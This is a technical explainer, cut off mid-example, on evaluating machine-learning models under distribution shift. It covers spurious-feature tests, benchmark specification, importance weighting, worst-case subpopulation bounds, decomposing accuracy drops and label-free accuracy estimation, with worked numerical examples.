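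Evaluators can edit the unstable feature and keep the label, or edit whatever determines the label and keep the rest. If a hotel review changes from "The hotel in Paris was wonderful" to "The hotel in Leeds was wonderful", the predicted rating should stay the same. If "wonderful" becomes "dreadful", the rating should fall. A test set needs both kinds of edit, because a model that gives every review five stars would pass every test where only the city changes.

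Such pairs can be used to measure how much a model relies on a feature. Suppose a model classifies a share w of the Coloured MNIST images by colour and the rest by shape. If the evaluator swaps red and green in every image, the share of answers that change is w.

Editing a picture can itself lower accuracy, for example by leaving a visible edge around a pasted bird. The evaluator can measure this effect by pasting the bird onto a different picture of the same kind of background. Suppose accuracy is 90% on the original pictures, 84% after this control edit and 62% after a change from water to land. If both edits damage the pictures equally, the editing accounts for six points of the drop and the change in the kind of background for the other 22.

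Generating whole pictures avoids the edges left by cutting and pasting, but it introduces other faults. The generator behind *Spawrious* sometimes left out the dog, so Lynch and colleagues captioned the pictures with a second model and kept only those whose captions contained the important keywords, such as "dog". This filter removes empty landscapes, but a caption that mentions a dog doesn't confirm that the dog is a corgi.

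Medical edits are harder to check by eye. *Adversarial counterfactual augmentation* creates a false association between age and Alzheimer's disease, using 7,860 brain images of patients aged 60 to 75 and 7,680 of healthy people aged 75 to 90. A classifier trained on these images can learn to associate younger brains with the disease, the opposite of the real pattern. The researchers then correct the classifier with examples from two image generators, one that makes a brain look older and one that makes it look younger. The same images could serve as test pairs, since a patient with Alzheimer's still has it in an older version of the image. But ageing and Alzheimer's both shrink the brain, so a generator that adds too much shrinkage would also change the evidence for the diagnosis, and the evaluator might mark a reasonable answer wrong.

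### How far an association has to change

A test can change an unstable association and still fail to expose the models that rely on it. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, call a pair of training and test distributions well specified if the best predictor on the training distribution does worse on the test distribution than the best predictor that uses only stable features. Otherwise, the test can't show any benefit from leaving out the unstable features.

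Coloured MNIST shows where the boundary lies. Take again a model that follows colour with probability w and shape otherwise. Shape matches the label 75% of the time everywhere. Colour matches it 85% of the time in the combined training data and at some rate q in the new domain. Then

ID accuracy = 0.75(1 − w) + 0.85w = 0.75 + 0.10w

OOD accuracy = 0.75(1 − w) + qw = 0.75 + (q − 0.75)w

Solving the ID equation for w and inserting the result into the OOD equation gives a straight line:

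OOD accuracy = 0.75 + 10(q − 0.75) × (ID accuracy − 0.75)

The slope is positive if q is above 75% and negative if it is below:

| Colour matches label in new domain (q) | Slope | Shape rule | Colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 75% | 80% |
| 75% | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | −2.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 10% | −6.5 | 75% | 10% |

If an evaluator reduced q, the rate at which colour agrees with the label, from 85% to 80%, the colour rule would lose five points but still beat the shape rule by five. Models that rely more on colour would still score better, although the evaluator might mistake the drop for a sign that the test had worked. The test becomes well specified only when q falls below 75%. The association doesn't have to reverse, because at 60% colour still agrees with the label more often than not but predicts it less accurately than shape does.

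Most models combine features instead of choosing one, which changes how much an unstable association must weaken before the model does worse than the stable feature alone. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and a stable and an unstable feature each equal y plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The best in-distribution rule adds the two features and is right Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% of the time, while the stable feature alone gives Φ(1) = 84.1%. If the unstable feature's signal shrinks from y to my in the new domain, the combined rule's accuracy is Φ((1 + m)/√2). This is lower than the stable feature's accuracy only when m is less than 0.41, which means the unstable feature has lost well over half its signal. If the signal stays the same and only the unstable feature's noise increases, the noise variance has to more than triple before the combined rule does worse.

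This agrees with the general condition in an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*: a test is suitable if the non-causal associations reverse in the new domain, or if their signal becomes weak enough compared with the noise. The abstract of a talk by Salaudeen, MIT LIDS's *Autonomy Tea Talk* (2025), describes the conditions as sufficient and in some cases necessary.

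### Accuracy on the line as a warning

Salaudeen and colleagues also prove that a well-specified test and a perfect upward line between ID and OOD accuracy almost never occur together. They conclude that the strong upward trends in many popular benchmarks indicate that those benchmarks can't measure reliance on unstable features. The table above shows the same pattern as their proof, with a negative slope wherever the shape rule wins.

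The proof concerns a line on which every possible model falls, but researchers can only plot the models they have. Suppose three models all follow colour on 20% of images and differ only in how accurately they recognise shapes, at 55%, 65% and 75%. In distribution they score 61%, 69% and 77%. In the original Coloured MNIST test, where colour matches the label 10% of the time, they score 46%, 54% and 62%. These three points lie exactly on an upward-sloping line even though the test is well specified. A model that used only shape would score 75% in both domains, 15 points above the line, but researchers would see this only if they had trained such a model.

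Before rejecting a dataset because of its upward trend, an evaluator should add models that rely on the suspected feature to different degrees. Teney and colleagues' penalty for similarity between classifiers can produce such models. The lack of a trend doesn't prove that a test is good either, since it can also occur when nearly every model fails, as on the hardest chest X-rays in the OODSelect experiments.

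Coloured MNIST easily meets the definition, because the best in-distribution rule gets 10% accuracy on the test distribution and a rule based on shape gets 75%. According to Stanford HAI's account of the work, many of the image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS do not meet it, because they show accuracy on the line. The account also reports that misleading associations are a problem in Civil Comments, a collection of two million comments from news sites. However, in their OODSelect experiments, Salaudeen and colleagues found a positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on their full test set from that collection and a negative one on about half of it, so part of a dataset can meet the definition even when the whole does not.

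Stanford HAI lists two recommendations that follow from this: preferring benchmarks without an upward trend and not averaging results across datasets. For example, DomainBed's headline average combines Coloured MNIST with six datasets in which backgrounds and styles may do little harm. A method that ignores unstable features could gain on Coloured MNIST and lose slightly on the other six.

Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why ordinary training looks so strong in DomainBed. It can't be the whole explanation, because IRM still did worse than ordinary training on *Spawrious*, which deliberately reverses its associations. Some methods evidently fail to find the stable features even when doing so would help.

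### Mild shifts and reversed ones

Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same upward trends. If unstable features rarely do harm in data from real hospitals, cameras and states, reversed associations may be rare, and a test built around one may prepare a model for conditions it will not encounter. Models that used all features did best on Nastl and Hardt's tasks, which supports this view, although Machlanski and colleagues replied that the non-causal associations hardly changed in those tasks.

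The two sides are estimating different quantities. For the model that follows colour with probability w, the loss of accuracy in a new domain is

ID accuracy − OOD accuracy = w × (0.85 − q)

A test on natural data estimates the whole product for one particular domain. If colour still matches the label 80% of the time, even a model that relies only on colour loses just five points, and that loss is too small for the evaluator to tell how large w is. A reversed or edited test reveals w, but because the evaluator chose q, the result doesn't show how often colour will fail in use.

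Average accuracy and accuracy in the worst domains both matter when choosing a model. Suppose colour matches the label 85% of the time in most new domains and 10% of the time in the others. The colour rule then has higher average accuracy than the shape rule as long as fewer than about 13% of domains are of the second kind, but in those domains it is still wrong 90% of the time.

An evaluator who can't estimate q might look for the worst value it could take. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) does this with a causal diagram in which the user marks the mechanisms that may change. The method then searches the distributions consistent with the diagram and the training data for the one with the highest error. For one classifier on Coloured MNIST, it found a worst-case error close to 100%, in a domain where the link between colour and label had flipped. The result depends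 on which mechanisms the user marked, and the method doesn't estimate how likely the worst case is.

How an association arose is often the better guide to whether it will hold in a new setting. Doctors insert chest tubes after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so a hospital that wants a model to read X-rays before diagnosis knows in advance that most of its collapsed lungs will have no tube. It should not rely on general statistics showing that natural shifts are mild. By contrast, a link between a disease and a patient's age has biological causes and is unlikely to reverse at the next hospital, although it may well be stronger or weaker there.

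### Which of two features a model follows

Evaluators can cross only a few features with the label, so it would help to know which ones a model is likely to prefer. An August 2026 study measured this for text by training classifiers on data where two features always occurred together, then testing them on the two missing combinations. In one example, all the computer code in the training data was in Spanish and all the prose was in English, so classifying by language or by the presence of code would fit the data equally well. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the fine-tuned model classified by language.

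The tests used 37 features with two values each, such as formal or casual, true or false, and harmful or harmless advice. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 could appear in all four combinations of values. Each of these pairs can be linked in two directions (Spanish with code, or Spanish with prose), which gives 1,326 contests. A language model wrote the passages, and another checked that each passage had the intended values. The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and trained probes, which are linear classifiers on a model's internal activations.

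The researchers measured how strongly each classifier followed feature a over feature b by its average log-odds on the missing combinations. A score of 5, for example, corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1. One number per feature, its strength s, was enough to predict most results:

score(a, b) ≈ s_a − s_b

This works like a chess rating, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. When the researchers left out one pair at a time and predicted its winner from the other pairs, they were correct for 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

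The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters throughout. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. One classifier, trained on emotional lies and sober truths, classified a sober passage as true even though every sentence in it was false. In a larger model with 27 billion parameters, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, harmfulness most of all.

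Suppose a developer wants a classifier to detect flattery, but in every training example of flattery the user is also asking for reassurance. The classifier may learn to recognise users who want reassurance instead, and it would still score perfectly on a held-out sample of the same data. Crossing the two features in the test set, by including flattery without requests for reassurance and such requests without flattery, would expose the error. The feature strengths suggest first crossing the intended feature with those that are stronger and also linked to it in the training data.

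They also suggest testing every combination separately. When the researchers added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, the classifier got the remaining one right in 69% of cases. In the other 31%, a test that covered only the added combination would have missed the failure. Most of these failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. How the features are paired can also matter. The model learned mood when trained on confident happy passages and hedged sad ones, but learned confidence when the pairing was reversed.

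The ranking is less certain than these percentages suggest. Fine-tuning and probes agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.63. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs learned neither and gave the same answer to nearly everything. AI agents wrote and ran most of the experiments, and the researchers did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but give the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. A language model asked to write a lie may also change its style, and the classifier could then rely on the style.

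### Features that nobody suspected

Every test in this section starts from a named feature, so these tests can miss unstable associations that involve features nobody thought to name. Adding features also soon makes it impractical to test every combination. Ten two-valued features crossed with a two-valued label give 2,048 groups, which would require about 1.8 million examples at 900 per group, the number needed for the chest-tube interval above.

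Testing on data from a new source can reveal a failure even if no one has identified its cause. Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI* reports on a study by DeGrave and Janizek's team, who assembled chest X-rays the way earlier papers on detecting COVID-19 had and trained several networks on them. The networks did well on held-out images from the same collection, but their accuracy fell by half on images that stood in for a new hospital system.

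A fall like that shows that something in the original collection misled the networks, and comparing their errors across the two sources can suggest what it was. The evaluator can then build a crossed test for that feature. OODSelect's subsets can also suggest features to test when their content is recognisable, as with the partly hidden bobcats in the wildlife data.

Sometimes the original data lack the examples needed for the crossed test, even after someone has identified the feature. According to the COVID-19 study, the usual remedies do not work when the outcome is perfectly associated with a feature such as the data source. If every X-ray with COVID-19 comes from one source and every X-ray without it comes from another, two of the four groups are empty. The evaluator then has to find patients without the disease at the first source and patients with it at the second.

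## Reweighting existing test data to estimate error under shift

Counting some of the existing test cases more heavily than others is enough when every group is present and only the proportions are wrong, but if a group is missing, the evaluator has to find new patients.

### Importance weighting

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients. The model is wrong on 30% of the 100 older patients and 5% of the 900 younger ones, so its overall error rate is 7.5%. At a second hospital, half the patients are older. If the error rate within each age group is the same there, the model's overall error rate will be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%.

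Importance weighting does this calculation case by case. Let p(x, y) be the probability of a case under P, the distribution of the test data, and q(x, y) its probability under the target distribution Q. Multiplying and dividing by p gives

R_Q(f) = Σ q × loss = Σ p × (q/p) × loss = E_P[(q/p) × loss]

The evaluator therefore multiplies the loss on each test case by the weight w = q/p and takes the average. An older patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a younger one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The 30 errors on older patients count as 150 and the 45 on younger patients as 25, for a total of 175 in 1,000 cases, which is again 17.5%.

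The ratio q/p covers inputs and labels together, so the evaluator needs an assumption to calculate it without target labels. Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) is the same in both distributions and cancels, which leaves q(x)/p(x). *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) credits this approach to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Under label shift, the weight is q(y)/p(y). In the skin-cancer example, the share of cancers fell from 20% to 2%, so cancers get a weight of 0.1 and harmless lesions get 1.225. With these weights, the 88.0% accuracy on photographs without ink becomes 94.3%, which matches the accuracy at the district hospital.

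If the assumption is false, the estimate will be wrong. For example, if the model were wrong on 40% of the second hospital's older patients, its overall error at that hospital would be 22.5%, but the weighted data from the first hospital would still give an estimate of 17.5%.

The formula also requires overlap, meaning every kind of case in the target must have some chance of appearing in the test data. If a kind of case has no chance of appearing, p is zero and its weight is undefined.

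### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few cases determine most of the result. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the age example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 100 × 25 + 900 × 0.31 = 2,778, so n_eff = 1,000,000/2,778 = 360. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) explains n_eff as the number of equally weighted cases whose average would have the same variance.

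That interpretation is exact only if the loss is equally variable for all patients. Here the loss varies more among the older patients, who also have larger weights. A sample of 360 would give a 95% interval of ±3.9 points around 17.5%, but the interval calculated from the two groups is ±4.5 points. The unweighted estimate of 7.5% had an interval of ±1.6 points.

Testing additional younger patients would hardly help. Increasing their number from 900 to 9,000 would raise the effective sample size only from 360 to 396. With the original data, the effective sample size would fall to 123 if 90% of the target patients were older.

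### Estimating the weights

The evaluator can get the weights by counting when there are only two age groups, but when each patient has dozens of measurements, almost every combination is unique and the weights have to be estimated. One way is to train a classifier on equal numbers of cases from both hospitals to predict which hospital a case came from. If the classifier gives a case probability π of coming from the second hospital, the case's weight is π/(1 − π), so a case with π = 80% gets a weight of 4.

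Kernel mean matching chooses weights without estimating the ratio. It keeps each weight between 0 and a fixed maximum, and makes the averages of a large set of features nearly the same for the weighted test inputs and the target inputs. Serov, Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2026), in *Kernel mean matching enhances risk estimation under spatial distribution shifts*, argue that it suits spatial data better than a classifier, which is trained to tell the two domains apart rather than to make their distributions match.

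Sometimes the second hospital can share only summary statistics, such as the average age of patients with and without a disease. For this case, *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2023) presents a method that looks for weights that make the first hospital's records match those averages. *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance* tested the method on five large US data sources, using each in turn to estimate model performance on the others. 95% of the AUC estimates were within 0.03 of the true value.

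Weights that fail to correct for a shift can have a larger effective sample size than weights that do correct for it. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) compares two ways of reweighting clinical trials to represent other populations. As the populations moved further apart, the effective sample size fell from 828 to 134 with one set of weights, but only from 899 to 644 with the other. The second set came from a logistic model that had failed to detect the shift. Estimates using those weights had four to seven times as much bias, and their 95% intervals contained the true value in as few as about 58% of cases. A large effective sample size means only that the weights are nearly equal, which is reassuring if the two populations are similar but not otherwise.

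Related measurements cause a further loss of precision that the weights don't reveal. If ρ_k is the correlation between the expected losses of measurements k steps apart, n measurements are worth about

n / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρ_k)

independent ones. For 1,000 hourly readings with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring hours, 0.81 across two hours and so on, that is about 53. Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026), in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, tested this correction on data from three monitoring networks. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the model's actual error in the target data:

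| Data | Shift | Usual interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-particle pollution | Later years | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| Ozone | Other stations | 74.4% | 88.4% |
| Weather | Other stations | 50.4% | 71.2% |

The correction widens the interval but leaves the estimate unchanged. Zaytsev and colleagues suggest that poor overlap and changes in P(Y|X) may explain the remaining failures. They also prove a bound that holds without the approximations behind these intervals, but in their simulations it gave a margin of more than 5 for a loss between 0 and 1.

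### The worst subpopulation of a given size

All these methods need some information about the target. If nobody knows where the model will be used next, the evaluator can search the existing test data for a mix of patients on which the model does badly. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021), the evaluator chooses some variables, Z, whose distribution stays fixed, and others, W, whose distribution may change among patients with the same Z. Everything else continues to depend on W and Z as before.

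Suppose the evaluator wants to know what would happen if doctors ordered a blood test for different patients while the patients' ages stayed the same. Z is then age and W is whether a doctor ordered the test:

| Age | Test ordered | Share of patients | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | no | 40% | 4% |
| Younger | yes | 10% | 14% |
| Older | no | 25% | 10% |
| Older | yes | 25% | 30% |

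The overall error is 13%. To find the worst half of the patients while keeping the age mix fixed, the evaluator takes the half of each age group with the highest error rate. In the older group, this half consists of the tested patients, who have 30% error. In the younger group, it consists of all the tested patients and some untested ones, with 8% error on average. The worst-case error is therefore 19%. Without the age restriction it would be 20.8%, but four fifths of the selected patients would be older, so the result would reflect a change in the age mix as well as a change in testing.

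For larger problems, Subbaswamy and colleagues use an equivalent formula. Let s be the size of the subpopulation as a share of all patients, and let μ(W, Z) be the expected loss for patients with given values of W and Z. Then

worst-case risk = E[η(Z) + max(μ(W, Z) − η(Z), 0)/s]

Among patients with the same Z, the share s with the highest expected loss lies at or above the threshold η(Z). The formula adds to η(Z) the average amount by which patients' expected losses exceed it, divided by s. For the younger patients above, the threshold is 4%. A fifth of them exceed it by ten points, which averages two points over the whole group and becomes four after division by 0.5. Adding these four points to the threshold gives 8%, which matches the direct calculation.

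With many variables, the evaluator has to estimate μ and η with flexible models, which learn slowly and tend to smooth out extremes. Inserting their predictions into the formula can give a badly biased result. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore use a "debiased" estimator:

1. Divide the test data into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the rest, train one model to predict the loss from W and Z, and another to predict the threshold from Z.
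3. Calculate the expression in the formula for every patient in the part set aside. If a patient's predicted loss reaches the threshold, add the difference between the actual and the predicted loss, divided by s.
4. Repeat this for each part and average the results.

The addition in step 3 corrects the first model's errors. If the model's predictions for the selected patients are three points too low on average, the correction adds three points. The final estimate converges at the usual 1/√N rate even if the two models converge more slowly, as long as they are not too slow. Small subpopulations still require a lot of data because the standard error grows roughly in proportion to 1/s.

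The clinical experiment used a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers trained it on emergency-department records from one hospital and evaluated it on 10,000 held-out patients. They kept demographics and disease status fixed and let decisions to order a laboratory test vary. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. In the evaluation data, the subpopulation with a 23% ordering rate on which the model performed worst contained 39% of the patients. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was about the same as its estimated accuracy on this subpopulation.

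This is encouraging, but the result comes from a single hospital, and the researchers needed to know its test-ordering rate to choose the right subpopulation. The smaller the worst subpopulations were, the weaker the link between having sepsis and getting the test, so the model would do worse at a hospital that tests patients indiscriminately. However, doubling the ordering rate lowered accuracy only slightly.

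As in the skin-cancer example, accuracy is a poor measure here. Only 2.1% of the patients have sepsis, and the method keeps disease status fixed, so a model that never diagnosed it would be 97.9% accurate in every subpopulation.

### Shifts as changes in mechanisms

It is hard to know how small a subpopulation to allow. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors order a test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If the evaluator looks for the 20% of patients on whom the model does worst, with disease status fixed, that group consists of healthy patients who had the test and sick patients who did not. The data contain enough of both, but no hospital would test only healthy patients.

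Thams and colleagues instead describe a shift as a change in one or more causal mechanisms, such as how doctors decide whom to test. For a yes-or-no decision with probability p, they add a number δ to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). With δ = 1, the testing rate rises from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones. The evaluator can also give the two groups separate values of δ, or change several mechanisms at once. Thams and colleagues limit the overall size of the changes, call the resulting set of distributions a "parametric robustness set", and look for the distribution in it with the highest error.

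Importance weighting can estimate the error for any δ. For example, if the share of healthy patients who are tested rises from 27% to 50%, each tested healthy patient gets a weight of 0.50/0.27 = 1.85. But a search for the δ with the highest estimated error will favour values whose estimates are too high by chance, just as picking the best of 20 models favours those that scored well by chance. The search is also computationally difficult because the estimated error can have many peaks.

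Thams and colleagues therefore replace the error with a quadratic approximation around the original distribution. For a single δ it is

R(δ) ≈ R(0) + aδ + ½bδ²

The coefficient a is the covariance between the loss and the decision to test, calculated among similar patients and then averaged. If the model makes more errors on tested patients, a is positive and more testing raises the error. The coefficient b is calculated the same way, but with the squared difference between each decision and its expected rate in place of the decision. Both come from the original data without weights. Fast algorithms can find the maximum of a quadratic function within a given distance.

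Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of tested healthy patients and 5% of untested ones. At a testing rate of 27%, its error on healthy patients is 9.0%, a is 2.95 points and b is 1.36 points. For δ = 1, the approximation gives 12.7%, close to the true 12.5%. For δ = 4, it gives 31.7%, but the true error is 19.3% and could never exceed 20%. The approximation is reliable only for small shifts. Thams and colleagues prove a bound on the approximation's error that grows with δ² and with how much the covariances change as the shift grows from 0 to δ.

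The researchers tested the method on a network that classifies faces as male or female. The faces came from an image generator, so the researchers could create new ones after any shift and measure the true accuracy. They allowed small changes in 31 probabilities, such as how often older women are bald, and searched for the worst combination on each of 100 separate test sets. Accuracy before the shift was 91.2%.

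| Average result | Quadratic approximation | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted accuracy after the chosen shift | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| True accuracy after the chosen shift | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Computing time | 0.01 s | 2.14 s |

The quadratic approximation found the more harmful shift in 96 of the 100 test sets. Importance weighting found milder shifts and overstated their harm. When both methods estimated accuracy under the shifts that the quadratic approximation had chosen, their estimates were about equally good, so the search caused the problem rather than the weights themselves.

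The chosen shifts also show what the network relies on. In a typical shift, the share of older women who are bald rose from 5% to 11%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92% to 87%. Such changes are easier to judge for plausibility than a list of selected patients, but the evaluator still has to set the limit on their size. With a limit four times as large, the average drop in accuracy was 23 points. The method also covers only shifts in recorded attributes, such as glasses becoming more common among older men, so it can't represent the effect of a new camera.

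### Splitting a drop in accuracy into parts

Once a few labelled cases from the new domain are available, the evaluator can measure the model's error there directly. Reweighting is then useful for finding out why the error has changed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first splits the change in error into the part that comes from applying the old error rates to the new inputs and the part that remains. Suppose the second hospital in the age example has an error of 22.5% because the model is wrong on 40% of its older patients. Of the 15-point increase, 10 points (from 7.5% to 17.5%) come from the larger share of older patients, and 5 come from the higher error among them. The paper then searches for subgroups with an especially large loss and for the variables responsible.

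This split again requires the old data to cover all the new inputs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the problem by comparing error rates only on inputs that are reasonably common in both domains. They define a shared distribution S, which gives each input x a probability proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), and divide the change in error into three terms:

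R_Q − R_P = (E_S[r_P] − R_P) + E_S[r_Q − r_P] + (R_Q − E_S[r_Q])

where r_P(x) and r_Q(x) are the expected losses on input x in the old and the new domain. The first term is large if the inputs common to both domains are harder than the old inputs were on average. The second measures the change in the relation between inputs and labels. The third is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the old domain. The weights come from a classifier that tells the domains apart, and the cases it finds hardest to place count most.

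In the age example, older people make up 21% of the shared distribution. The three terms are 2.6, 2.1 and 10.3 points, so changed inputs account for 12.9 points and the changed relation for 2.1. The first method gave 10 and 5 from the same data because it measured the changed relation on a population that is half older, where that change has a larger effect. Cai and colleagues report similar conclusions for several definitions of S. Even so, the result is better for identifying the main cause than for assigning exact points to each cause.

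They tried the method on models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job:

| Training data | Main cause of the drop | Remedy | Accuracy in the target, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Changed relation | Add education to the inputs | 61% → 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | Inputs absent from training | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
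| Too many people aged 25 or under | Changed inputs | Reweight the training data | 69% → 80% |

In the first case the target was Maryland, where people are better educated on average, and in the other two it was the general population. A "changed relation" may therefore mean only that an important variable is missing from the inputs. The researchers had created these problems themselves, for instance by removing education, so they knew which remedy to try. Another analyst could have learned from the decomposition that some variable might be missing, but not which one.

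Separating the causes of an accuracy loss can also explain why a remedy fails. On satellite images, Cai and colleagues examined a training method that makes the features of the old and new images hard to tell apart. The method reduced the loss due to changed features, as intended, but the relation between features and labels changed more, and overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary training.

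### Bounds from several domains

Even without labels from the new domain, data from several old domains can be used to bound the worst-case error. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* does this with causal diagrams. For each old domain, the user marks which mechanisms may differ from those in the new domain, so the method can take each mechanism from an old domain that shares it.

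For variables with a few possible values, the method can then consider every possible mechanism. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause can respond in only four ways: always yes, always no, the same as its cause, or the opposite. Its mechanism is a set of probabilities for these four responses. The search covers all sets of probabilities that reproduce the data from the old domains and agree across domains wherever the diagram requires it. With enough data, the bound is tight, meaning that some new domain consistent with the user's assumptions would have that error. In one small example, the first old domain shares the label's mechanism with the new domain, and the second shares the input's. A classifier with errors of 11% and 6% in the old domains has a worst-case error of 18% in the new one.

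Another example compares three classifiers. The label has ten causes, and about 20% of the time an unrecorded factor flips it:

| What the classifier uses | Old domains | One new domain | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and a clue to the flips | 1%, 4% | 49% | about 90% |
| The causes only | 20%, 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A consequence of the label | 3%, 5% | 4% | 5% |

The clue is almost always right in the old domains but may become useless or misleading in a new one. The consequence is a safe choice because the user has declared its mechanism fixed. If that declaration is wrong, the 5% guarantee does not hold.

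On Coloured MNIST, the worst-case error was about 95% for ordinary training, 90% for Group DRO and 65% for IRM, compared with 25% for a classifier trained on greyscale images. For larger problems like this one, neural networks represent the mechanisms. The user still has to supply the diagram, which is hard for most images and texts.

### Cases that the data do not contain

Reweighting can make rare cases count for more, but it can't supply cases that are missing. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of using emergency-department records to judge how a model will perform in intensive care, where some events occur that are never seen in an emergency department. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* describes the same problem for treatment rules. If a rule prescribes an action that doctors never took with similar patients, evaluators cannot tell from the data what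 would follow.

The failure may not be obvious. If the first hospital had tested no older patients, a program that normalises the weights would match only the younger patients across the two hospitals and report an error of 5% for the second hospital instead of 17.5%. The other methods have the same limit. The worst subpopulation consists of patients already in the data, and no finite δ can make a zero probability positive. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability.

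Cases that are nearly absent are almost as troublesome. Suppose 20% of the target patients are on a ventilator, but only one of the 1,000 test patients is. That patient gets a weight of 200, and the effective sample size falls to about 25. Whether the model is right about this one patient changes the estimated error by 20 percentage points. Capping the weight makes the estimate steadier but leaves ventilated patients underrepresented. Zaytsev and colleagues saw this on housing data. Capped weights worked well under moderate shifts, but when overlap was poor, they could not reproduce the target distribution and left a bias.

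When the test data don't cover some of the target patients, an evaluator who knows the uncovered share u can still report a range for the overall error. If R is the estimated error on the covered patients, the overall error lies between (1 − u)R and (1 − u)R + u. With R = 10%, the range is 9.5% to 14.5% if 5% of the patients are uncovered, and 7% to 37% if 30% are. The range doesn't account for sampling error, and it assumes that the estimate for the covered patients is sound.

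The share u is not always visible in the inputs. A ventilated patient can have the same oxygen reading as a healthy visitor to the emergency department. If the records don't include ventilator use, the two patients look alike and overlap appears complete. The weighted estimate would then use the model's results on healthy visitors to predict its errors on ventilated patients. Detecting the difference would require labelled records from intensive care.

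## Estimating accuracy in a new domain without labels

A hospital considering a model often has thousands of its own X-rays but no confirmed diagnoses for them, because each diagnosis takes a specialist's time. Several methods estimate accuracy in the new domain using the model, labelled test data from the old domain and unlabelled inputs from the new one. Each method works for some shifts and fails for others, often with no visible sign of failure.

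### Why no method works for every shift

Take the earlier flu example, in which 60% of people with flu and 10% of other people cough. When 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, only 40% of those who cough have it, so a model that knows nothing else about them does best by answering "no flu" every time, and is right for 90% of patients. Later, the share of patients who cough rises from 15% to 35%. Two explanations fit:

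- Flu has spread and its symptoms are the same (label shift). Half the patients now have flu, and the model's accuracy is 50%.
- The clinic has started inviting people who cough, and 40% of them have flu, as before (covariate shift). About 17% of patients now have flu, and the model's accuracy is 83%.

The old records and the new inputs are identical in both cases, so no calculation from them can tell which accuracy is correct.

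Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even an evaluator who knew the old distribution and the distribution of new inputs perfectly could calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new domain only if a further assumption determined P(Y|X) there. Anyone who knew P(Y|X) could also write down the best possible predictor, so estimating accuracy is as hard as finding that predictor. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough to calculate the accuracy by importance weighting, but the evaluator has to know which one holds. Leest and colleagues point out that most label-free methods assume P(Y|X) has not changed.

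The proof concerns arbitrary classifiers, so it does not rule out methods that assume something about how trained models behave, for example that they become less confident where they make more mistakes.

### Using the model's confidence

A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. If the model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. But neural networks tend to be overconfident, so their average confidence in a new domain is usually higher than their accuracy.

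Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use the change in confidence instead:

estimated new accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence)

This "difference of confidences" assumes that the model is overconfident by the same amount in both domains. The researchers also used labeled, artificially distorted images to fit a regression that predicts the loss of accuracy from this difference. On natural shifts, the regression had 46% less error than the other methods they tried. Regressions on standard distances between distributions did worse on these shifts than plain average confidence.

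Garg and colleagues propose a different method, average thresholded confidence:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled data from the old domain.
2. Find the threshold for which the share of old-domain examples with higher confidence equals that accuracy.
3. Apply the same threshold in the new domain. The share of examples above it is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a model gets eight out of ten old images right, and these are its confidences:

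| Domain | Confidence on ten images | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62, 0.55 | 0.83 |
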